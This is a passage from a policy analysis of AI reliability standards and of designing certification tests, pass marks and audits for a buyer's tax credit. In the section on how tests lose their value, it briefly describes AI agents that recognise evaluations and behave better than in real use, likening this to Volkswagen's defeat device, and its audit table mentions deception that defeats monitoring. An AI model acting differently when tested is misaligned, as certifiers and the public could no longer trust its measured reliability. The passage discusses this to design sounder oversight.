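4. **Enquiry.** All ISO members have three months to comment and vote on a draft international standard. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Approval.** Members hold a two-month yes-or-no vote on the final draft, with the same thresholds.
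6. **Publication.** ISO's central office issues the text.

Suppose a committee has 30 participating members and 40 countries vote on its draft. The draft needs votes in favour from 20 of the 30 members, and it fails if 11 of the 40 countries object. These thresholds make it hard to publish a standard that many countries dislike, but they also favour wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

### Which documents can support a certificate

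Besides standards in the strict sense, ISO publishes technical specifications, for subjects that are still developing or where members cannot yet agree, and technical reports, which only provide information. A vocabulary can be a full international standard even though it contains only definitions.

A document can support a certificate only if it contains requirements. *ISO 20400 certification* (2023), a note for buyers, explains that certificates of conformity with ISO 20400, a standard on sustainable purchasing, have no value because the standard offers only recommendations. Standards writers use "should" for a recommendation and "shall" for a requirement. An auditor cannot check "The system should be reliable" but can check "The system shall complete at least 990 of 1,000 tasks, chosen at random from last month's requests."

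ISO's *Conformity assessment for standards writers* advises committees to state requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where these make sense. A test method should specify how to choose the samples, what to record, and the limits for acceptance and rejection. It must not specify who runs the test, because the maker, a buyer and an independent body should all be able to use it. The advice permits requirements in technical specifications but warns against relying on a technical report alone. ISO does not issue certificates, so a scheme also needs certification bodies and someone to accredit them.

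If a law required "certification to the ISO definition of reliability", nobody could therefore supply it. The definition could only be one part of a longer document.

### Two definitions of reliability

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the main AI vocabulary and defines reliability as the "property of consistent intended behaviour and results". The definition does not mention correctness, but a later clause does. According to ISO/IEC's summary of that clause in a proposal for another document, a reliable system provides the required predictions, recommendations and decisions "consistently correctly" while in operation.

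The technical specification *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022) contains two definitions of reliability. One is worded the same as the definition in the AI vocabulary but is labelled "cybersecurity" because it comes from an information security vocabulary. The other, for systems in general, is the engineering definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, "for a given time interval, under given conditions". According to the notes, the interval can be in any suitable unit, such as hours, operating cycles or distance, as long as the unit is clear. The conditions include the mode of operation, the surroundings and maintenance. For an AI agent, the natural unit would be tasks, and maintenance would presumably include model updates.

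Suppose an airline lets its refund agent settle a claim with either cash or a voucher, and counts both as correct. The agent settles 500 claims a day for 30 days, all within the rules. It has performed as required, without failure, for 15,000 claims under known conditions, so it meets the engineering definition. But when an auditor submits the same claim ten times, the agent pays cash six times and issues a voucher four times. Its results are not consistent, so it arguably fails the AI vocabulary's definition. The airline could reply that it intended the variation, and the definition doesn't settle whether intended variation counts as inconsistency.

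The engineering form is better for a safety incentive because an applicant has to state an interval and conditions before making any claim. Under the other form, a developer could run an agent ten times, get the same result each time and call it reliable. Neither form limits how often a system may fail, so the drafter of a scheme has to add a numerical limit to either one.

The two vocabularies also differ on robustness. The AI vocabulary refers to maintaining performance under "any" circumstances, which is impossible to achieve or test. TS 5723 uses the same definition but replaces "any" with "a variety of", so a tester can at least list the circumstances. The AI vocabulary is still being revised. SIST's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026), the Slovenian edition, uses a corrected text from December 2025, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology*,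 from Germany's standards institute, records that a second amendment began in October 2025.

### Reliability in the quality model

ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems* (2023), adapts an older model of software quality to AI. Reliability is one of the new model's main characteristics and has five sub-characteristics. The examples in the table apply them to the refund agent.

| Sub-characteristic | Rough meaning | Example |
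|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Works without faults in normal use | The agent rarely breaks down on ordinary claims |
| Availability | Is there when users need it | Customers can reach it at midnight |
| Fault tolerance | Keeps working when a component fails | It copes when the booking database is slow |
| Recoverability | Restores its data and state after a failure | It doesn't pay a claim twice after a restart |
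| Robustness | Keeps its level of correctness when circumstances change | It handles misspelled claims as well as tidy ones |

Correctness belongs to a different characteristic, functional suitability. According to the model, AI systems do not usually provide full correctness, since "a certain error rate is expected". Robustness concerns only whether a system maintains its level of correctness, whatever that level is. An agent that settles 60 per cent of claims correctly in all circumstances is perfectly robust, and could also do well on the other four sub-characteristics of reliability. The definition of robustness is also partly circular, because robustness is part of reliability but its description includes conditions "encompassing generalization, resilience, reliability".

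A draft revision, published in Europe as CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), replaces "maturity" with "faultlessness" and keeps the other four parts of reliability. It makes safety a separate main characteristic, with parts such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning", which would help a scheme reward safety and reliability separately. The draft also adds environmental sustainability and a quality model for AI services. Members voted on it from December 18, 2025 to March 12, 2026, and ISO/IEC's project page, *Quality models for AI systems*, still lists it at the close of voting. The European version is planned for publication in July 2027.

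The quality model contains no numbers. A companion document, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024), explains how to evaluate each characteristic and suggests methods such as expert panels, field trials and comparison with an existing system. It leaves out exact measurements and thresholds because these vary from system to system. That is reasonable for a company's quality department, but two companies could follow the guidance faithfully and get results that can't be compared. The planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Measurement and guidance for quality evaluation of AI systems*, will include a set of quality measures.

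### The project on reliability assessment

The document most relevant to a buyer's credit is a planned technical specification, TS 25570, "Reliability assessment of AI systems". A working group on trustworthiness circulated an outline in August 2024, and the committee's members voted on the proposal between October 29, 2024 and January 27, 2025. The proposal cites ten policy documents, from India, the United States, Japan, South Korea, China, Britain, Australia, Canada and the European Union, that call for reliable AI. It argues that reliability measures are well established for software but still missing for AI.

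ISO/IEC began the project on February 12, 2025. On May 27, 2026, it reached stage 20.20, meaning that the experts had started to study a working draft. The milestone dates on the proposal form are out of order, but the latest, May 15, 2027, is presumably the target for publication. That looks optimistic, since the project was still in the preparatory stage a year earlier.

ISO/IEC's outline separates reliability assessment from testing. A test compares an output with the expected output, while an assessment uses a log of failures to estimate the chance that the system will run without failure for a stated period. The assessor fits a statistical model to the log and uses it to calculate the reliability. The outline lists six kinds of model, including the Gompertz, Weibull and Musa-Okumoto models from the study of self-driving cars, and includes plans for separate chapters on machine learning,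 deep learning and reinforcement learning.

Most of these models treat failures as a process that slows down as engineers make repairs. If m(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t, the probability of running for a further x hours without a failure is

exp(−[m(t + x) − m(t)])

One of the six, Musa's basic model, assumes a limited stock of N failures that appear at a falling rate:

m(t) = N(1 − e^(−bt))

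Suppose a log gives N = 50 and b = 0.02 per hour. After 100 hours of testing and repair, the model predicts 2.6 failures in the next 24 hours, so the chance of a day without failures is about 8 per cent. After 300 hours, the chance is about 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that each repair removes a failure without adding new ones, and that the system receives the same mix of inputs throughout. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model whose developer keeps retraining it. The choice of statistical model also affects the result. The outline reports which one fits each self-driving car company, but omits how weak some of those results were.

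One of the outline's two sample cases is an agent that reads a user's email and calendar and proposes meetings with clients. The outline counts it as a reliability failure if the agent misidentifies the participants or proposes a meeting that overlaps with another. The developers can then collect such cases, estimate how often they occur, change the system and check the new estimate against past data. The other case, mentioned earlier, is a product that breaks when its underlying language model changes. Both cases are realistic and show that the drafters had current AI products in mind as well as traditional software.

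According to the proposal, reliability assessment does not determine whether an output is "factually correct, fair, safe, secure, ethical or robust". This is the proposal's most important point for anyone drafting an incentive, because if the assessor counted only breakdowns, a credit based on the reliability figure could reward an AI legal assistant that invents court cases.

The limit is hard to reconcile with the meeting agent, whose failure is an incorrect output. The two could be consistent if someone else decides what counts as a failure and the assessment only estimates how often it will happen, but the final text would then need to specify who decides. The limit also conflicts with the other documents from the same subcommittee. The proposal commits to developing reliability "as listed in" the quality model, which treats robustness as part of reliability.

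| Document | Type | States a period of use? | Correctness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Vocabulary | No | In the explanation only | Separate from reliability |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Vocabulary | In one of its two definitions | Depends on what is "required" | Separate from reliability |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model | No | Separate from reliability | Part of reliability |
| TS 25570, as proposed | Method of assessment | Yes | Outside the assessment | Outside the assessment |

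### The banking example

The outline gives one example of the method used on a bank's software, which included a "rule engine" that applies rules defined by its users. After extensive testing, the engine's measured probability of running for an hour without a failure was 10⁻⁸. The developers then set a target of an 85 per cent chance of running for 24 hours without a failure. They found and fixed 45 more potential failures, and the engine has had no reported failures since.

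The printed figure, a 10⁻⁸ chance of an hour without failure, is very hard to believe. With a constant failure rate λ, that chance is exp(−λ), so λ would be −ln(10⁻⁸), or about 18.4 failures an hour. At that rate, a bank would have installed a program that failed about every three and a quarter minutes, after extensive testing by engineers and users.

If the 45 hidden failures contributed equally to the failure rate, each would have occurred about ten times a day. A day of ordinary use would then have revealed almost all of them, without rigorous code analysis.

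The drafters may have meant that the probability of *failure* in an hour was 10⁻⁸, since engineers do use numbers of that size for equipment on which lives depend. But the engine would then have had a 99.99998 per cent chance of running for 24 hours without failure, far above the 85 per cent target, and there would have been no reason to look for more faults. The target is modest, because it allows an average of one failure every 148 hours.

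| Reading of the figure | Failures per hour | Chance of 24 clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| As printed: 10⁻⁸ chance of a clean hour | 18.4 | Practically zero |
| Reversed: 10⁻⁸ chance of a failure in an hour | 0.00000001 | 99.99998% |
| The developers' target | 0.0068 | 85% |

Neither reading fits the story, so the number is probably a mistake, or the outline omits something essential about how the bank measured it. The outline also doesn't give the length of the later run, so the successful ending is uninformative. Nineteen clean days in a row would be enough to support the 85 per cent target with 95 per cent confidence. The example also uses a rule engine whose users write the rules, so even a correct version would provide little evidence about whether the method works for a learned system.

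Comments and votes are meant to catch errors in an early outline. But this error concerns the quantity that the whole document is about, and a tax inspector might not notice a similar error in a claim.

### The European route

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't set a reliability requirement as such. It leaves the technical detail of Article 15 to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

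A company that follows one of these standards gets a legal benefit called the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's request, authorities must presume that a system meets the law's requirements if it conforms to a harmonised standard, but only for the requirements the standard covers. The Commission must also have published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An authority can still show that a particular system breaks the law. The presumption is in effect a safety incentive attached to a mandate, because companies may ignore the standard but must then prove compliance another way.

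The standards are far behind schedule. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and a new one set for August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

That first standard covers quality management systems, meaning a developer's procedures rather than the behaviour of its products. The draft standard prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, is the closest to reliability. ISS (2025), the Serbian standards institute, closed its national comment period on the draft on January 6, 2026. The draft sets high-level requirements for AI systems of all kinds, so it is unlikely to contain a failure rate that would suit both a hospital and a recruitment agency.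 More specific standards would have to set suitable rates.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a standard whenever the enquiry vote is positive, and to address the comments in the next version. They call this exceptional and temporary, but it means companies may have to follow a text with faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The EU has also postponed the rules, partly because the standards were missing. In *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, Pala (2026) reports that the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI inside other products will apply from August 2, 2028. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) reports that systems on the market before the new dates need not comply unless they are significantly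 changed, which gives companies a reason to launch risky products early. A hiring system launched before December 2027, for example, could stay exempt indefinitely.

The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, which power most agents. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring the presumption of conformity. A safety incentive could therefore borrow a European standard for management procedures today, but not one for reliability.

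### The American route

In the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition of trustworthy AI. It uses the engineering definition of reliability from TS 5723. The "valid" requirement means the system must also suit its intended use, which covers some of what TS 25570 omits. But the framework is voluntary and sets no failure rates. The Texas defence for companies that substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile therefore gives courts little help in deciding whether a product was reliable.

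More recently, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on keeping AI agents secure, including the risk that a model causes harm without any attack. Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues answered in March 2026 with Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which argues that unreliable behaviour is itself a security problem. For example, if an airline's agent approves three of five identical refund requests, the airline isn't enforcing its own policy. Rabanser and colleagues add that New York City's official chatbot gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who had asked the same question.

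Their main request is that NIST set common test protocols for agents, including repeated runs, tests with altered inputs and checks of an agent's confidence, because researchers don't agree on how to measure reliability beyond accuracy. They also ask for quality control of benchmarks, since wrong answer keys distort the results, and for guidance that matches reliability levels to uses. For example, an agent that handles money would have to be more consistent than an internal research assistant. Companies would repeat the tests regularly.

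The submission distinguishes between agents that help a person and agents that act alone. A programmer who reads every suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong a tenth of the time, but an unsupervised agent with the same error rate may be unacceptable. A buyer's credit could easily include this distinction, for example by requiring a higher pass^k from agents that can spend money without approval.

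Rabanser and colleagues are less convincing when they say the tools are ready to standardise. Their submission cites the preprint from a month earlier, which contained a faulty formula for outcome consistency. If NIST had copied that formula into a protocol, removing it might have taken years.

### Failure targets that depend on the harm

The Princeton submission cites IEC 61508, an established standard for industrial safety systems, as a model for matching reliability to risk. The worse the harm a dangerous failure could cause, the lower the permitted probability of failure and the stricter the development rules. The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, level 1 requires a probability of failure below 1 in 10 each time it is needed, and level 4 requires one below 1 in 10,000.

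None of the AI documents would set different reliability targets for an agent that recommends films and one that calculates insulin doses. With a scale like that of IEC 61508, a scheme could require 29 failure-free trials at the lowest level and about 30,000 at the highest, using the calculation behind the rule of three. Testing would then cost more for more dangerous products, and cheap, harmless ones would not need expensive certificates.

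But the levels apply to a specific safety function, not to a whole product. This suits a boiler's shutdown valve, because an engineer can describe exactly when it should close, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent should not do. IEC 61508 also relies heavily on disciplined design, not just test results, and developers don't design a learned system line by line.

ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) suggests a partial answer. It covers AI inside safety functions, as well as ordinary safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. The airline could place a simple program between its refund agent and the bank to block any payment above $500. Engineers can test that program by classical methods, whatever the agent does. The agent could still make a thousand wrong payments of $400, so the airline would also need a limit on the daily total. Because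 the document is a technical report, it can inform a scheme but not serve as its test.

### Whether to standardise early

The first reason to set standards early is to agree on terms. The introduction to ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary notes that shared concepts allow buyers to compare products on properties such as reliability and safety. Without them, two developers can use "reliability" for different measures, such as pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and pass^5 (success in all five).

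A common format would also let evidence accumulate, which the existing public records of AI agents don't allow. A standard could require every developer to record the version, the type of task, the number of attempts and the number of failures. Researchers could then test different formulas on the same data, even if they disagreed about which was best.

Europe has had to postpone legal duties because the standards were not ready, and a credit for reliable products would be delayed for the same reason. Meanwhile, buyers would rely on whatever tests the largest developers chose to publish.

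However, the methods are immature. The banking example and the consistency formula both contain errors in basic quantities, and outsiders took time to find the error in the formula. Standards are also slow to correct. TS 25570 will take at least two and a half years from proposal to publication even if it meets its target, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. A developer that has spent millions on passing one test will also oppose replacing it with a better one.

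The other worry is that large companies have too much influence over standards. ISO's experts take part as individuals, but someone has to pay for their time, and a large AI company can more easily spare an engineer for three years of meetings than a university or a charity can. A complaint to the European Ombudsman questioned the transparency of the European committee for AI standards and the range of experts on it. Soares cites an analysis by two campaign groups in which business groups accounted for 69 per cent of the Commission's meetings in 2025, and non-governmental organisations for 16 per cent. Those figures concern lobbying of the Commission, so they are only indirect evidence about the committees. Waiting would not necessarily reduce the influence of large companies, because they also write the tests that buyers use when there is no standard.

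The case for standardising quickly is strongest for definitions and records, so it would make sense to start with those and leave formulas and pass marks until later. An agreed list of what to record does little harm if it is incomplete, but a bad formula can send money to the wrong products. The technical specification suits material that falls between these two groups, since ISO publishes such documents for immediate use and expects to revise them after feedback.

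A scheme that cites any of these documents should name the edition. According to ISO's advice to standards writers, a reference without a date normally means the latest version, including all amendments. If a tax credit required evidence on the reliability characteristics "in ISO/IEC 25059", the revision would change what applicants had to show from maturity to faultlessness, without any decision by the legislature. A dated reference avoids this, but officials then have to review it whenever a new edition appears, or the credit will continue to apply an outdated test.

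## Turning a definition into a pass or fail test

No published standard sets a pass mark for AI reliability, so a government that wants to offer a buyer's credit has to write its own. Suppose it offers online shops a tax credit for using a reliable customer-service agent, and defines "reliable" as handling at least 95 per cent of requests correctly. This definition doesn't specify which version of the agent to test, which requests to use and how many, who does the testing, or when the result expires. If the rules don't answer these questions, developers will choose the answers that favour them.

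### What the certificate covers

A certificate could apply to a model, to a product built on the model, or to a product in one particular use. Certifying models would be cheapest, because one test could serve thousands of products. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a component's safety is a poor guide to the safety of the whole system. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still help with it once software gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. A model with worrying habits can also be fairly safe behind strong controls. Reliability, too, depends on the scaffold (the software around the model) as well as the model itself.

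Certifying a product is better, but the developer can change the product without changing its model, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". They also describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and people assume the others are just as good.

The safest choice is therefore to certify a named version and its settings for a stated use, as in Zhao's billing-service example. Here the certificate might cover version 3.1 of the agent, with refunds capped at $200, answering questions in English about orders, deliveries and refunds. A shop that serves its customers in Spanish would get no credit until the developer paid for another test.

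The tester then needs realistic requests, which it could draw at random from those that customers of many shops sent in the previous three months. Taking one request per customer and restarting the agent each time would keep a single misunderstanding from spoiling several runs. One attempt at each request is enough, because a shopper normally asks once. If a use needed many successes in a row, the test would use pass^k instead. Hostile requests belong in a separate test.

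The rules also have to cover how to score requests that the agent passes to a human. If handovers count as successes, an agent that hands over everything scores 100 per cent, but counting them as failures gives the developer a reason to make the agent guess. One compromise is to count sensible handovers as successes, but only up to a tenth of all requests.

### Where to put the pass mark

The obvious test is 200 runs with a mark of 190, since 190 is 95 per cent of 200. If the agent's true success rate is p and the runs are independent, its chance of passing is the chance of ten failures or fewer:

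Σ C(200, i)·(1 − p)^i·p^(200−i), for i from 0 to 10

An agent with a true rate of 93 per cent passes about 17 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 95 per cent, which meets the definition, fails about 42 per cent of the time.

The test becomes much weaker if developers can try again. With five independent attempts, the 93 per cent agent's chance of passing at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.166)^5 ≈ 0.60

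So a developer who keeps applying with a substandard agent is slightly more likely to get a certificate than one who applies once with an agent that meets the standard.

A stricter rule would require the lower confidence bound on an agent's success rate to exceed 95 per cent. An agent would then pass only if one with a true success rate of 95 per cent or less would score that high less than 5 per cent of the time. With 200 runs, passing would take at least 196 successes.

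| True success rate | Passes at 190, one attempt | Passes at 190, five attempts | Passes at 196, one attempt | Passes at 196, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 17% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 95% | 58% | 99% | 3% | 13% |
| 97% | 96% | Almost 100% | 28% | 81% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The strict rule keeps out the 93 per cent agent, but it also rejects most agents that are better than the law requires. A developer needs a true rate of about 99 per cent to be confident of passing, so under this test a statutory standard of 95 per cent is in practice close to 99.

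Suppose 100 developers apply once each, half with agents that are 93 per cent reliable and half with agents that are 95 per cent reliable. The mark of 190 certifies about 37 of them, including 8 with substandard agents. If everyone gets five attempts, it certifies about 79, including 30 with substandard agents. With one attempt each, the mark of 196 certifies one or two. All three results are poor because 200 runs are too few to separate agents two points apart.

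More runs are the only way to reduce both kinds of error at once. The drafter can start by choosing two pass rates. For example, an agent that is 95 per cent reliable should pass no more than 5 per cent of the time, and one that is 97 per cent reliable should pass 90 per cent of the time. Meeting both rates takes roughly 900 runs. If an expert spends five minutes on each, checking takes about 75 hours instead of 17, and a product with large sales could easily cover that cost.

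Repeated attempts are easier to deal with, because the scheme could make developers register every attempt in advance and add the results together. The 93 per cent agent would then need 950 successes in its 1,000 runs, and it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of getting them. Developers could still rehearse in private as often as they liked, but submitting whichever of five equally good versions had the luckiest rehearsal wouldn't improve their chance of passing a test with fresh questions.

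Whether to favour the strict or the lenient mark depends on which mistake does more harm. Certifying a 93 per cent shop agent wastes some public money and annoys a few customers. Rejecting a 95 per cent agent pushes shops towards rivals that may be worse. Neither mistake is clearly more serious here, so the extreme strictness of the 196 rule is hard to justify. The rule would make more sense for an agent that schedules hospital appointments.

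### A separate limit for severe failures

The scheme needs a list of severe failures, written before testing begins, because ten wrong delivery dates in 200 runs might be tolerable but ten refunds to strangers would not be. For the shop agent, the list could include paying the wrong person, revealing another customer's details and changing an account without permission.

An average hides these failures because they are rare. An agent that commits one such failure in every 500 requests loses only 0.2 percentage points from its success rate. Chance alone typically moves a 200-run score by about 1.5 points, so nobody would notice the difference. In two-thirds of 200-run tests, the failure wouldn't occur at all.

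Giving severe failures extra weight doesn't solve this. If each one counts as ten ordinary failures, an agent that sends one refund to a stranger and handles the other 199 requests perfectly would score exactly 190 and still get its certificate.

A separate limit on severe failures needs its own number of runs. By the rule of three, 200 runs without a severe failure show only that the rate is probably below 1.5 per cent. A shop with 100,000 requests a year could still have as many as 1,500 severe failures. To show a rate below 0.1 per cent, the tester needs about 3,000 runs without one. A program can do much of the checking by comparing each payment with those the shop's rules allow, but spotting a leaked address in a long reply is harder.

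Testers can find faults faster by concentrating on risky situations, such as two customers with the same name or a caller who claims to be someone's husband. Runs of this kind don't give a failure rate for ordinary traffic, so they should supplement the 3,000, not replace them. Because a zero-tolerance test also rejects some agents that meet the limit, a developer should be able to fix the fault and apply again, but the first result should stay on the public record.

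### How tests lose their value

These calculations assume that the test measures the same thing for every applicant. That becomes less true the longer a test is in use, especially if money depends on the result.

Developers can tune a product to the questions they expect without breaking any rule, and leaked questions make this easier. If 40 of the 200 questions leak, an agent that normally answers 93 per cent correctly might get all 40 right. Its chance of getting at least 190 right overall would then rise from 17 to 43 per cent, although it would be no better at answering customers' questions.

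Wrong answer keys hurt honest applicants. If ten keys were wrong, an agent that answered every question correctly would score 190, so a single real mistake would fail it. An agent that had memorised the leaked keys, including the errors, could score 200.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, was for a time the leading test of AI coding. Human developers had screened the problems before release, but in February 2026 OpenAI declared that the benchmark had lost its value. As Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a tax credit had required a given score on the benchmark, the government would have been paying partly for models' memory of the problems.

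A manufacturer can also build the cheating into the product. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had put software in its diesel cars that detected an official emissions test, using clues such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the run, and switched the pollution controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory tests were accurate, so repeating them would not have exposed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

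Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a learned system might do something similar without anyone intending it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) refers to the organisation's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models' awareness of being evaluated affects their behaviour. An agent that met only polite, complete and slightly artificial requests during testing could learn to recognise them and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A certifier could then pass an agent that is unreliable in practice.

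### Private tests, later checks, expiry and clawback

Fresh, private questions for each applicant are the best protection against leaks and models tuned narrowly to the test. Brundage and colleagues suggest running tests in a secure environment where the company can't watch, and having companies promise not to keep the questions or train on them. Testers can also plant distinctive "canary" text in the questions to check later whether a model was trained on them. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes. The certifier could publish each set of questions after retiring it, and correct any certificate that depended on a wrong answer key.

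After deployment, testers have to open ordinary accounts and behave like ordinary customers, because fresh questions won't expose an agent that recognises tests in general. Brundage and colleagues point out that special treatment for assessors would undermine checks on a platform's controls, and the same applies here. Suppose testers hold 200 such conversations a month and order a full retest after more than 15 failures. An agent whose success rate had fallen to 90 per cent would trigger a retest in the first month about 86 per cent of the time. An agent still at 95 per cent would do so about 4 per cent of the time, so developers would face few false alarms.

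Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification". Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would be flagged or downgraded when one of them changes materially. They concede that nobody yet agrees on what counts as material. If every update required a new test of 900 runs, a developer that updated its agent every two weeks would need about 1,950 hours of checking a year, roughly one person's full-time job. The developer might also delay an urgent security fix to keep its certificate.

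A more practical rule would require a full test for a new model or a new tool and a short one for smaller changes, with a few weeks' grace for security fixes. The certificate would expire after a year in any case, because customers' requests change even if the agent doesn't. Developers won't always report their updates, but certifiers can use automated tools to look for changes in a model's "fingerprint", a statistical pattern in its answers. Shops should keep the credit for the months before a certificate lapsed, since they couldn't have known about the change.

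Clawback works best against deliberate cheating like Volkswagen's. The government should recover the money from the developer, not from shops that relied on the certificate in good faith. A developer abroad may be out of reach, so the scheme could require a deposit before issuing the certificate. If an agent passed without cheating but with some luck, and later scored 94 per cent, clawback is a bad response, and withdrawing the certificate for the future is enough.

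The four remedies deal with different problems. A scheme that can adopt only two should probably use private questions and checks after deployment, because an expiry rule does little if nobody looks for undisclosed changes, and clawback works only if someone discovers the fraud.

### Who can do the checking

Letting developers test their own products costs the government least. Energy Star, the American label for energy-efficient products, relied heavily on manufacturers' own claims until 2011. In 2010 GAO investigators invented several companies, submitted 20 fake products and obtained the label for 15, including an alarm clock that ran on petrol. This raises a problem for Arbel, who uses energy-efficiency credits as the model for a buyer's credit.

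The EPA responded by barring manufacturers from using the label until an accredited laboratory had tested the product and an independent certification body had reviewed the results. Certification bodies also retest a sample of labelled products each year, generally at least a tenth of the models they cover. The retests matter because a manufacturer can send the laboratory a carefully chosen refrigerator. An AI developer could likewise give the tester a better version of its agent than the one it sells.

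Customers can't replace an independent tester. A shop that uses the agent has the best record of how it performs, but under a buyer's credit the shop loses money if the agent fails the test. Its records are useful evidence as long as someone else chooses which conversations to examine.

Government testers have no such conflict, but there are few of them. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and that its American counterpart has far fewer resources. They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety assessments of the most advanced AI. Ordinary software-testing companies could probably test a customer-service agent, which would leave the specialists free to test more dangerous systems.

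### When the company pays the tester

A private tester that fails too many products may lose customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

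The researchers ran an experiment with 473 plants. In the treatment group, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that other technicians would repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, they also earned more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

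The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. It is still the best evidence available, and a credit scheme could copy all of the changes at little cost. Every applicant would pay the same fee into a fund, the scheme would choose a qualified tester by lottery, and a second tester would repeat a sample of the work. With only two or three qualified testers, however, a developer could still win favor with all of them.

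Brundage and colleagues reach a similar view from the history of finance, where auditors competing for clients gradually began giving approval without proper scrutiny before the 2008 crisis. They note that financial rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. There are so few leading AI companies that a specialist auditor could hardly stay below that limit. Insurers could pay auditors instead, because an insurer loses money if an auditor is too lenient. Brundage and colleagues say evidence on alternatives is limited and don't recommend a particular one.

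Staff can have conflicts of interest too. Many experts own shares in AI companies, and excluding all of them might leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and make everyone else disclose theirs.

### How deep an audit has to go

Independence doesn't help much if the auditor sees only what the company chooses to show. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, with higher levels for audits that deserve more confidence. A higher level doesn't mean the company is safer, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible. The costs are very rough estimates from January 2026.

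| Level | Length and cost | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps in documents | Any deliberate concealment; undisclosed systems |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sampled areas; sophisticated fraud |
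| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

At level 1, auditors mostly work through the developer's ordinary interface and accept what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Level 3 gives them full access to every model and the right to investigate anything. Level 4 adds unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware, and is meant to be strong enough for a treaty between rival countries. Brundage and colleagues thought level 1 was already achievable, recommended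 level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

Most of this would be excessive for the shop agent. The certifier can buy the service and count failures, and it needs inside access mainly to confirm that the tested version is the one on sale. Cost is another reason to limit the requirements. With a credit of 10 per cent, a developer would need sales of $3 million to $6 million for its customers' credits to match the price of a level 1 audit. Requiring level 2 for every product would restrict the credit to the largest companies.

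Deeper audits make sense if an incentive depends on a company's conduct, or on dangers that don't show up in ordinary use. Arbel wants the buyer's credit to cover certification that a model resists deceptive alignment, and a few hundred ordinary conversations aren't enough to certify that.

### What access developers actually give

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but the resulting agreements differ considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information would help criminals or competitors if published, so the company lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms of METR's agreement. OpenAI's agreements, announced in November, vary between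 assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one of them, and Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes much of Apollo Research's.

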